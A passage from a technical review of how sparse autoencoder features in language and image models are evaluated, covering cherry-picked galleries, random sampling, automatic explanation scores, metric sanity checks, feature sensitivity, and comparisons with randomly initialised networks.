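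The main explanation is that similar sentences lie close together in BERT's activation space, and each dataset occupies its own region. The top sentences in any direction are therefore likely to be neighbors and to share a topic. Latitude is similar. The northernmost towns in Italy are in the Alps and the northernmost towns in Australia are in the tropics, but latitude doesn't measure how alpine or tropical a town is.

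Some directions kept their meaning across datasets. For 1.9 percent of unit-word pairs, the word became steadily more common or steadily less common as the unit's activation rose, and this held in all four datasets. That is far more pairs than chance would produce. Within a single dataset, the figure was 23 to 30 percent.

The problem may be milder for dictionary features, which are inactive on most inputs and are usually learned from a broad mix of text. But the result for random directions shows that a clear pattern in the top examples is very weak evidence that a direction is special.

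Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, and took their top examples from the data used to train the dictionaries. They also tested one feature, for the Golden Gate Bridge, on other inputs. It was active on images of the bridge, although the dictionary was trained only on text, and it was the most active feature, on average, in the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. These tests are good evidence that the feature responds to the bridge in many forms. They could not reveal unrelated things that also activate the feature, because the researchers chose inputs about the bridge.

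### Strong activations and weak ones

As with units in image networks, the top few examples for a dictionary feature can give a false impression of the rest. Bricken and colleagues measured this for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 percent of their data but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98 percent where the feature was strongly active and 25 percent where it was barely active. Someone who saw only the top examples would conclude that the feature responds only to Arabic script.

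*Towards Monosemanticity* describes its group's earlier work as too focused on top examples, which can make a polysemantic unit look as if it has one meaning. For its ratings, the paper therefore divided each feature's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from across the range. Strong activations fitted the interpretations better than weak ones, possibly because the learned direction is slightly off and so partly overlaps with other features.

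Templeton and colleagues showed examples from each feature's top 20 inputs, with a larger random selection one click away. They also had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activating inputs for each of four features, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the labels well, and weak ones matched less well. For example, a feature for transit infrastructure was weakly active on repair instructions about which through-holes to use. Templeton and colleagues were not very worried about this, because large activations have the most effect on the model. That is a reasonable defense of the feature as a description of the model's behavior, but it doesn't justify treating every activation as a sign that the concept is present.

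### A gallery and a random sample

Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 features and only 1 percent look clean, all by chance. That is still 1,000 features, more than enough for a gallery. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, of which about 12 million were active at least once in their check. If only one in a million of those looked clean by chance, there would still be 12 to show. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about the typical feature from the number of good examples in a paper.

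A small random sample reveals much more. If 140 of 200 randomly chosen features are clean, the best estimate for the dictionary is 70 percent, and the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.064

So the true share is probably between 64 and 76 percent. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the dictionary:

| Random features rated | Clean | Likely share in the dictionary |
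|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 57–83% |
| 200 | 140 | 64–76% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 67–73% |

These ranges assume that the ratings are correct. In the BERT experiment, both annotators saw a pattern in 14 percent of the random sets, and they disagreed about another 38 percent. On average, then, each annotator saw a pattern in about a third of the random sets. If raters of dictionary features were equally generous, they might rate 70 of 100 features as clean when only 55 were meaningful, because they would also accept 15 of the other 45. A larger sample would not correct this error, but rating some random sets alongside the features would measure it.

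Bricken and colleagues published both selected examples and a random sample. The selected examples were four features they studied closely, for Arabic script, DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing computer data as text), which they called "cherry-picked". For the random sample, one author rated 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which intervals came from features and which from neurons. The ratings, out of 14, covered confidence in the interpretation, how specific it was, and how well the activations and the promoted words fitted it. The median rating was 12 for intervals from features and 0 for those from neurons.

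These ratings are much better evidence than the gallery. The rater had a stake in the result, but he scored neurons low, so he was not finding meaning everywhere. The sample left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they were never or almost never active. Counting all 460 as failures would probably not change the median much, since they make up only 11 percent of the dictionary. Readers can also check the result in a public browser that shows the features in random order.

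Templeton and colleagues likewise wrote that their four introductory features were "not intended to be a representative example". *Scaling Monosemanticity* also reports a manual comparison of 50 random features with 50 random neurons and an automated comparison of 100 of each. In both comparisons, features were clearly easier to interpret. These results support the claim that the average feature is easier to interpret than the average neuron, but they don't show how many features have correct labels. A commenter on the forum post *i am the golden gate bridge* recommends the paper's online catalog, which shows 1,000 random features from each dictionary.

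Both papers disclosed how they chose their examples, which earlier work on image networks did not always do. Borowski and colleagues found hand-picked image units only slightly easier to interpret than random ones, which they could learn only by testing a random sample.

### Testing thousands of features at once

The gallery problem also has a statistical form, known as the multiple-testing problem. If a researcher tests 32,768 features for a link to sentiment at the usual 5 percent threshold, the test will flag about 1,600 of them even if none is related to sentiment. One remedy is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false.

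Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this with a method called knockoffs. For each feature, a program generates an artificial partner, the knockoff, which imitates how the feature varies with the others. The program does not look at the labels, so the knockoff cannot add any information about them. Enkhbayar then trained one classifier on the features and knockoffs together to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and computed for each feature

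W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, and W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless features have W at or above t. For a target of 10 percent, the method chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

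Suppose 60 features lie above 0.1 and 8 below −0.1. The ratio is (8 + 1)/60, or 15 percent, which is too high. If 40 lie above 0.2 and 3 below −0.2, the ratio is (3 + 1)/40, or 10 percent, and the method selects those 40.

Enkhbayar applied the method to a dictionary for Pythia-70M, a small language model, using 4,096 sentences. The method needs more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 most active of the dictionary's 32,768 features. The method selected 129 of those 512.

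Enkhbayar writes that researchers can report that at most 10 percent of these 129 features are false. That claim is too strong, because the guarantee limits only the average false share over many repetitions. The guarantee also requires knockoffs that match the real features' distribution. Enkhbayar generated them from a bell curve, but SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero.

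The paper's other main conclusion, that about 75 percent of the 512 features are noise or spurious correlations, does not follow. The method limits false discoveries but not missed features, and it can reject a feature that is related to sentiment if another feature carries the same information. The 512 features were also the most active ones rather than a random sample, so the result does not extend to the whole dictionary.

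Knockoffs are still a clear improvement on picking the features with the highest correlations. But they test only whether a feature's activations help predict a label. As Enkhbayar acknowledges, this does not show that the feature affects the model's behavior.

### What one well-studied feature can prove

The best defense of showcases is that one good example, typical or not, is enough to prove that something exists. Bricken and colleagues called their four close studies an existence proof, and Templeton and colleagues wrote that their aim was "just to demonstrate that interpretable features exist".

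Labeling a feature accurately requires studying it thoroughly. Templeton and colleagues noticed a feature that was active on a misspelled variable name in a Python program. It was also active on the same mistake in two other programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English, so it was not a general typo detector. It also responded to division by zero and invalid inputs, so they widened the label to "code error". Raising the feature's activation made the model produce an error message for a correct program, and lowering it far below zero made the model give the output that a faulty program would have produced without the bug.

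The first misspelled variable is weak evidence for the label, because it was the reason for choosing the feature. The later tests are much stronger evidence, because the feature could have failed them. A feature in a dictionary of millions that looked clean by chance would be unlikely to pass several new tests of different kinds.

Leavitt and Morcos generally consider it a weak result to show that something exists, with an exception for cases where there was strong evidence that it didn't. Dictionary learning partly fits this exception. In 2023 it was unclear whether SAEs could find features with a single meaning, and in early 2024 it was unclear whether they would work on a large commercial model. A few convincing examples answered both questions. Now that researchers widely accept that such features exist, another gallery of examples adds little.

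Showing that a feature exists is also a poor basis for judging whether a model is safe. Templeton and colleagues found features related to deception but warned against reading much into them, because a model can represent deception without being deceptive. An auditor who finds no feature for a dangerous topic in a dictionary cannot conclude that the model does not represent it. The model that Templeton and colleagues studied could list all the London boroughs, but they found features for only about 60 percent of them in their largest dictionary.

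## Do automatic explanation scores measure how well a feature is understood?

Language models both write and grade the labels for large dictionaries. The grading resembles the experiments in which people used a unit's visualizations to predict which of two photographs would excite it more, except that a language model makes the predictions from the label alone.

### Guessing the activation on every token

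In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) developed the method for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They showed GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron, with the activation on each token, and asked for a short explanation. Then, in a step called simulation, GPT-4 received only the explanation and some passages, and guessed the activation on each token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the guesses and the true activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

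*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an automatic way to score explanations of dictionary features. The researcher records a feature's activations on 50,000 passages of 64 tokens and picks the 20 with the strongest activations. GPT-4 writes an explanation from 5 of them. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, then uses the explanation to predict the feature's activations on 5 other top passages and 5 random ones.

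Researchers use this mix, known as top-and-random sampling, because a small random sample would rarely contain an active token. But a label also gets credit merely for separating top passages from random ones. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, calculated how large this credit can be for 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons. A guesser who knew each passage's average activation, but nothing about individual tokens, would score 0.288 on average, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160.

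OpenAI reported explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Even explanations with good scores did poorly on a stricter test. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested whether each neuron was active on all text about the concept named in its explanation and on no other text. The most confident explanations still had high error rates, and intervening on the neurons had little or no effect of the kind the explanations implied.

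### Yes-or-no questions

A dictionary feature is inactive on nearly all tokens, so predicting *whether* it is active matters more than predicting how strongly. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) therefore turns the test into yes-or-no questions. In detection, the judging model reads the label and a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the model reads the label and a passage with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marks fit the label.

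A label that names the right word but not the right context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using both. Both are also much cheaper than simulation. With Llama 70B as the judge and 100 passages per feature, they estimated that scoring 100,000 features would cost $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. Simulation would cost between $3,600 and $18,700, depending on the method.

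They also found that the choice of examples affects both the label and its score. Labels written from top-activating examples were concise and rarely matched inactive passages, but they missed many weaker activations. Labels written from examples across the whole activation range covered more of the weaker activations but were sometimes too broad to be useful. A test that uses only top-activating examples cannot show which weaker activations a label misses.

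The way a test is constructed can also reveal its answers. In the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, inactive passages have an average of 3.6 marked tokens, while active passages have 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and checks only whether a passage has the number of marked tokens used for that feature's inactive passages. The rule's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on active and on inactive passages, was 96.9 percent, compared with 83.8 percent for the language models given the labels.

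The language models probably had not used this clue. When Chen removed it and retested one of them on the new items, its score hardly changed. Chen does not conclude that published rankings of dictionaries are wrong, but recommends reporting every score next to the best score a rule can get without reading the label.

### 98 percent accuracy from a label that is mostly wrong

The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Recall measures how much of the feature's activity a label covers, and precision measures how often the feature is active where the label applies. The label "the word *stop*" is too broad, so it has perfect recall but low precision. "*Stop* after *don't*" is too narrow and has low recall, although its precision is perfect.

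It is hard to detect that a label is too broad when the feature is rarely active. Suppose a feature is active on 200 of 100,000 tokens, and its label fits those 200 and 4,800 other tokens. The label's precision is 200/5,000, or 4 percent. A test might use 50 active tokens and 50 random inactive ones, with a judge that applies the label perfectly. The judge gets all the active tokens right. The label fits 4,800 of the 99,800 inactive tokens, or 4.8 percent, so the judge gets about 2.4 of the 50 inactive ones wrong. The judge's expected accuracy on all 100 tokens is 97.6 percent.

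Other measures look just as good on this test. The table includes the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and the correlation, computed with activations treated as either on or off.

| Measure | 50 active and 50 random inactive tokens | All 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 95% |
| Recall | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 95% | 4% |
| F1 score | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Correlation | 0.95 | 0.20 |

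A better scoring formula does not help if the sample contains far too many active tokens. Accuracy is also misleading when measured on all tokens. The feature is inactive on 99.8 percent of them, so a label that fits nothing would be 99.8 percent accurate. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), which tests labels on 50 active and 50 random inactive passages, warns that accuracy can mislead for this reason.

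A standard benchmark, *SAEBench* (2025), has a similar problem. It tests each label on 14 passages: 10 random ones, 2 with the feature's highest activations and 2 drawn with a preference for high activations. If the random passages are all inactive, a judge that always answers "inactive" gets 10 of 14 right, a score of 0.71. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured an average score of 0.839 on this benchmark for a widely used dictionary. That is above 0.71, but a reader who assumed that chance was 0.5 would overestimate the margin.

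More random inactive examples would help, but a test may need a very large number. If the label in the example fitted only 200 inactive tokens instead of 4,800, its precision would be 50 percent. A test with 50 random inactive tokens would then find 0.1 errors on average, so most tests could not distinguish this label from a perfect one.

A remedy that takes less work is to choose inactive examples that are likely to show that a label is too broad. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes up to 50 inactive examples on which a feature with a similar decoder direction is active. If all 50 inactive tokens in the example above came from the 4,800 that fit the label, accuracy would drop from 98 to 50 percent. A label can also be accurate but not specific to one feature, because one description can fit many features (*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*,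 2026).

### Sanity checks for the metrics

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) applied the idea behind the saliency randomization tests to the metrics that score explanations. Seriously damaging a correct explanation should lower its score.

They illustrate this with a neuron that is active on pictures of pets. The test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" and "pet" both get perfect recall, and "dog" and "pet" both get perfect precision. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures that fit the label *and* activate the neuron by the number that do either. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

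The two checks generalize this example. Both start from a list of the inputs that contain the correct concept. The Missing Labels test removes a random half of the list, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The Extra Labels test adds random inputs until the list is twice as long, which imitates one that is too broad. A metric passes only if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 percent of neurons in both tests. This must hold both for real neurons and for simulated ones that match a concept perfectly.

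Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. The table shows how often some of the metrics detected the damage on real neurons.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | no |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | no |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | no |
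| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | no |
| Correlation, uniform sample | 99% | 100% | yes |
| F1 score | 94% | 100% | yes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | yes |

Several of the methods that failed are in common use. Asking people whether a neuron's top examples fit its label measures only recall. A detection or fuzzing test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages measures balanced accuracy. Correlation passed with a uniform sample but failed with top-and-random sampling, which Bills and colleagues used. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, the early dictionary papers by Bricken, Templeton and their colleagues also used top-and-random sampling, with a rank correlation that failed.

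The metrics fail mostly on rare concepts. For simulated neurons active on more than 10 percent of inputs, every metric except recall passed the Extra Labels test. As activity became rarer, the failing metrics stopped distinguishing a perfect explanation from one twice as broad. Dictionary features are designed to activate rarely, so they are among the worst cases for these metrics.

The results were essentially the same when the researchers replaced the random additions with real broader categories, which are more like real mistakes. They also tested the metrics on neurons whose function they knew, such as the final units of a classifier, and measured how consistently each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. Correlation did best, scoring 0.88 out of 1, but fell to 0.66 with top-and-random sampling. They describe passing the two checks as necessary but not sufficient.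 For example, cosine similarity passed but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

### Text that fits the concept but does not activate the feature

Low precision may mean that the label is too broad, or that the label describes the right concept but the feature misses most instances of it. The second case matters to an auditor who uses a "harmful request" feature to find harmful requests, because the top examples cannot show which requests the feature misses.

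In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separated the two possibilities by leaving out the label. They gave a language model 15 short passages that activate a feature and asked it to write 10 more of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. When they added automatically written labels to the request, the new passages activated the feature less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

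In a dictionary of a million features for the language model Gemma 2 2B, most of the tested features had high sensitivity, but the values ranged from 0 to 1. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with the explanation score (0.24). Of 1,347 features with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 percent) were active on half or fewer of the new passages that should have activated them, and 23 were active on a fifth or fewer.

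The new passages might have been bad imitations. To check this, annotators, including members of the team, compared passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79 percent of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of passages that did activate it. These similar rates largely rule out bad imitations by human standards. But a passage may look right to a person and still lack a detail the feature depends on. In that case, the feature is reliable and people have misunderstood its concept.

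Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for dictionaries with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. It also fell with dictionary size in smaller SAEs of seven types. The method only scores features that have at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens and stay active when the examples are shortened. This excluded 51 percent of features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79 percent in the million-feature ones, so the averages describe mostly common and simple features. High sensitivity is also not enough by itself, since a feature that was active on all text would have perfect sensitivity.

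### Why paraphrasing can switch a feature off

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigates one cause of low sensitivity in TopK SAEs, which keep at most k features active on each input. It measures how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase.

Suppose k is 3 and the four highest scores are 5.0, 3.2, 1.10 and 1.08, so the feature with 1.10 is active and the one with 1.08 is not. If a paraphrase changes these two scores to 1.07 and 1.09, the second feature becomes active instead of the first, although the network's representation of the text has barely changed. In a large dictionary for GPT-2 with k at 128, the gap between the lowest active score and the highest inactive one was below 0.01 for 54 percent of the inputs. Activations closest to the cutoff disappeared after paraphrasing 94 percent of the time, compared with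 0.6 percent for those farthest from it.

The researchers varied both dictionary size and k to find out which was responsible. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare features, defined here as those active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs.

| What varied | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features allowed per input (k = 32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
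| Dictionary size (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Raising k improved reconstruction but made rare features less reliable, so a researcher who chose k by reconstruction error alone would have picked the least reliable dictionary. An extra training objective, which keeps active features ranked above their closest competitors on paraphrases, raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.8 percentage points with little effect on reconstruction. Some of the remaining failures to activate on paraphrases may be correct, because a feature that detects a particular wording should switch off when the wording changes. The study left out features active on less than 0.5 percent of inputs, so it provides little evidence about the rarest ones.

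These results conflict with those of Tian and colleagues, who found that sensitivity fell with dictionary size and rose with the number of features active per input. The studies may disagree because Tian and colleagues started mostly from each feature's strongest activations, which are far from the cutoff, whereas Huang and colleagues counted every activation, including the many weak ones added when more features are active. Neither study tested this explanation.

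### Explanation scores for images

Dictionaries for image networks lacked a comparable score until recently, and researchers often judged them by reconstruction error or by the geometry of their directions. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted simulation to images. They divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, and a model describes each square. A language model reads the descriptions of five top-activating images, along with the feature's activation in each square, and writes an explanation. It then reads descriptions of five other top-activating images and five random ones, and uses the explanation to predict the feature's activation in each square. The score is again the correlation between predicted and actual activations, and it fell to about zero when the researchers shuffled the descriptions as a control.

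Of the 21 people recruited for a user study, 16 gave usable explanations and were kept in the analysis. They did the same two tasks, working from the images themselves, for one feature that responds to branches and one that responds to water. Across 14 images, their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62. This is encouraging, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, and both features have obvious meanings. The language model also predicted the activations better than the average participant did.

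Chiaburu and colleagues then compared the new explanation score with six standard metrics on 27 combinations of SAE, image network and dataset. The metrics included reconstruction quality, sparsity, the similarity of dictionary directions, and the monosemanticity score, which measures how alike the images that activate a feature are. None of the six correlated strongly with the explanation score. Only three pairs of standard metrics correlated strongly with each other, two of them in the opposite direction from what the researchers had expected.

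In one image network, a researcher could conclude that an SAE helped or that it didn't, depending on the metric. At all four layers tested, the network's own units had higher monosemanticity scores than the SAE's features but lower explanation scores.

The study does not show which metric is right. The descriptions lose visual detail, which may explain a low explanation score, and the score relies on the top-and-random sampling that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' checks. The SAEs also had unusually many features active at once, about half of the 12,288 in one of the three types and a fifth in another. The language-model SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied had fewer than 60. The metrics might agree better on sparser dictionaries.

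One way to avoid the disagreement is to compare features with concepts that people have already labeled. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, then checked the matches using pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute. They found that enlarging a dictionary can weaken the match between its features and the attributes. This approach gives a clear right answer, but only for concepts that have been labeled.

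### Better than judging by looks

Automatic scores have faults, but they are better than visual appeal, which researchers often used to choose between versions of feature visualization. A score can contradict a researcher's impression. OpenAI, for example, gave low scores to most of its own explanations. Automatic scoring can also cover a large random sample, which a person inspecting a gallery cannot do.

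There is also evidence that the scores agree with human judgments. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. In *C²R* (2026), a language model used labels to predict whether features would be active. Its answers matched human answers 97.3 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. If most of the answers were "inactive", the correlation is more informative, because two judges who usually answer "inactive" will often agree even if they disagree about the active cases.

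Agreement with people shows that a language model can apply a label much as a person would, but not that the label is right, because people who see the same unrepresentative passages will overlook the same errors. A low score also does not show that a feature is meaningless. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature with a detection score of only 0.6 that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs.

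Scores for individual features also depend heavily on details of the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) varied the text collection, the random choice of examples, the model that wrote the explanations and the wording of the explanations. Together, these choices affected scores more than the type of SAE did. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features under one random choice of examples overlapped with the ten highest-scoring under another about as much as expected by chance. Detection was the most stable measure overall. Fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the explanation changed. This is hard to reconcile with Paulo and colleagues' study, in which fuzzing agreed well with people, unless the two implementations differ in some important way.

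Averages over many features are much more stable. When Chanin repeated the SAEBench test five times on one dictionary, the average score varied by about 0.5 percent. That is precise enough to detect large differences, such as the advantage of dictionary features over neurons that Paulo and colleagues found. But when Chanin compared four similar types of SAE, each trained from three seeds, the explanation score did not reliably distinguish them. A stable average can also be misleadingly high. Korznikov and colleagues found that partly random dictionaries scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

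## Do dictionaries of untrained networks look as meaningful as those of trained ones?

The randomization test for saliency maps has a counterpart for dictionaries. A researcher fits one SAE to a trained language model and another to a copy with random weights, then compares the two dictionaries. If a good score shows that an SAE has found something the model learned, the second dictionary should score much worse, because the random copy has learned nothing.

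### Five versions of one model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. These models are transformers, so each token starts as a vector, called its embedding, and every layer adds to it. The SAEs were trained to reconstruct the resulting vector after a given layer.

The researchers compared the trained model with four altered versions. In two of them, they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, and only one of these two kept the trained embeddings. The "step-0" version was Pythia's published checkpoint from before any training. The control kept the trained weights but replaced the embeddings with random noise, drawn again each time a token occurred, so "dog" had a different vector each time it appeared.

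For each version, they trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens, with 32 active features per token and 64 times as many features as the activation vector has entries. They did this at every layer in the smaller models, every second layer in the 1-billion-parameter model and every fourth in the largest. They then drew 100 random features from each dictionary. Llama 3.1 70B labeled these features and graded the labels by fuzzing, in which it judges whether marked tokens fit a label. The score is the chance that this judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

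| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights | Explanation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained | High |
| Randomized except embeddings | Trained | Random | Similar to trained |
| Fully randomized | Random but fixed | Random | Similar to trained |
| Step 0 | Random but fixed | Random | Similar to trained |
| Control | New noise at every occurrence | Trained | Low |

The control had trained weights and still scored badly, while two of the high-scoring versions had no trained weights. In all the high-scoring versions, each token always enters as the same vector. The control is an extreme case, since a trained network never receives such noise in normal use, but the pattern suggests that the scores mostly reflected regularities in the text.

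On explained variance and other standard measures, the trained and random versions were also much closer to each other than to the control. Another common measure is how much of the model's ability to predict text survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. It can't be used for this comparison, because a random model predicts text badly with or without the replacement.

The result held for two models when Heap and colleagues used ten times as much training data, and for one model when they varied the size of the dictionary and the number of active features. They also trained an SAE for the 1-billion-parameter model with only twice as many features as the activation vector has entries and only 4 active at a time. Its explanation scores stayed about the same even though it reconstructed the activations clearly worse, which is a weakness in the score. The score does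 reflect some defects, since it dropped sharply in the later layers when they trained an SAE on just 1 million tokens.

### Features tied to a single token

Dictionaries of trained and untrained networks look different on inspection. In a random sample of features from the largest model with randomized weights, one feature at layer 28 was active on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". Another, at layer 20, was active on "Stark", whether the text was about Starkville, a lighting company or Tony Stark. In the trained model, a feature at layer 8 was active on "Development" and "Authority" in phrases such as "Economic Development Authority".

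Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens. They took a feature's top-activating examples, added up its activation on each distinct token, and divided by the total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The entropy is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A feature that is active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits. A feature with 90 percent of its activation on one token and 10 percent on another has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and one with its activation spread evenly over four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits.

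In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers combine several words into more abstract features. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. So entropy, which does not depend on the labels, distinguished the trained models from the random ones, while the explanation scores could not.

High entropy alone is not a sign of quality, because the control had the highest entropy, and its features were active on many tokens with no pattern that a label could capture. Entropy and explanation score are most informative together. In the random versions of the largest model, features active on a wider range of tokens tended to have worse labels. The trained version also had features that were active on many tokens and still scored well. One would hope to find such features in a trained model, but they have little effect on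 an average that also includes many single-token features.

The examples also show how poor an automatic label can be. The language model wrote that the "lat" feature responds to common nouns, proper nouns or adjectives "found in various contexts", and did not mention the three letters, which a person would have noticed at once.

### Why random layers produce sparse features

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations, which are compatible. The first is that text is already a sparse combination of features before it reaches the network, and random layers preserve this structure. Suppose an input has the form x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zero strengths and the columns of D are the features' directions. A layer that multiplies x by a weight matrix W gives

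Wx = (WD)z

The strengths z have not changed. Only the directions have, from the columns of D to those of WD.

In the earlier example, stripes were at (1, 0), grass at (−0.5, 0.87) and wheels at (−0.5, −0.87). If W has the arbitrary rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), these directions become (2, 0), (−0.13, 0.87) and (−1.87, −0.87). A picture with stripes at strength 2 becomes (4, 0), which is still one active feature along one direction. An SAE could therefore find "stripes" after this layer, although the layer has learned nothing about stripes.

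A real layer also contains a nonlinear step, so the researchers tested random networks with two layers of weights and a ReLU between them. They generated artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and trained SAEs on the data before and after it passed through a network. For comparison, they did the same with Gaussian noise, which has no sparse features.

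Before either input passed through the random network, the SAEs needed far less activity to reconstruct the artificial data than the noise to the same accuracy. Afterward, the gap nearly closed. This supports the second explanation, that random networks can make their input look sparse even when it was not. Real word embeddings also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through a random network.

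They do not settle which explanation matters more in Pythia, but the experiment weakens a common argument for dictionaries. If a few directions can reconstruct noise that has passed through a random network, sparse and accurate reconstruction is not good evidence that a network stores learned features.

### The same pattern in an appendix from 2023

Two earlier studies found clear differences between trained and random models, which seems to contradict this result. However, the explanation scores in the first study, by Bricken and colleagues, are consistent with it.

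They shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model, which keeps the distribution of weights but destroys their arrangement, and trained a new dictionary on the result. This dictionary contained many single-token features, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Other features were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as code, and the researchers could not interpret them convincingly. They concluded that training had created a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would produce.

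The trained model's features did better when a person rated them, but the random model's had the higher median under automatic scoring. Bricken and colleagues explain this in an appendix by separating out single-token features, those for which the same token had the largest activation in all 20 of the strongest examples. The random model had more of these features, and they were purer, often responding to the same token even at their weakest activations, which made them trivially easy to label. Among the remaining features, the trained model's scored higher, and the random model's did about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

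The human ratings favored the trained model partly because of their design. Up to 3 of the 14 points depended on whether the words a feature promotes fit its interpretation, and in a random model they fit only by luck. Rewarding this fit is reasonable because SAE training doesn't use a feature's effects, and patterns in the text can make a feature's activations look meaningful without making its effects meaningful.

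An automatic version of this check clearly distinguished the two models. A language model read each feature's label and judged which words the feature was likely to promote. Its median accuracy was 74 percent for the trained model's dictionary and 50 percent, the same as guessing, for the random model's. The check is easiest in a one-layer model because features there affect the output almost directly. In a deeper model, researchers have to intervene on the feature and observe what changes.

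### Chess positions that no single move reveals

The other study, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), avoids labels entirely. It used two small transformers that predict the next move in chess or Othello. The models receive only lists of moves, but linear classifiers trained on their activations can recover the board position almost perfectly, so the models must represent it internally. Researchers can therefore list concepts that a good dictionary should contain, such as "there is a knight on f3", whereas they have no such list for ordinary text.

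For chess, the list has 768 entries, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. To calculate coverage, the researchers take the highest F1 score any feature achieves for each entry, then average these scores. For board reconstruction, a more demanding test, they use 1,000 games to find all features that indicate some entry with at least 95 percent precision, then reconstruct the positions in 1,000 other games using only those features. The table gives the best result for each approach.

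| Approach | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear classifiers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

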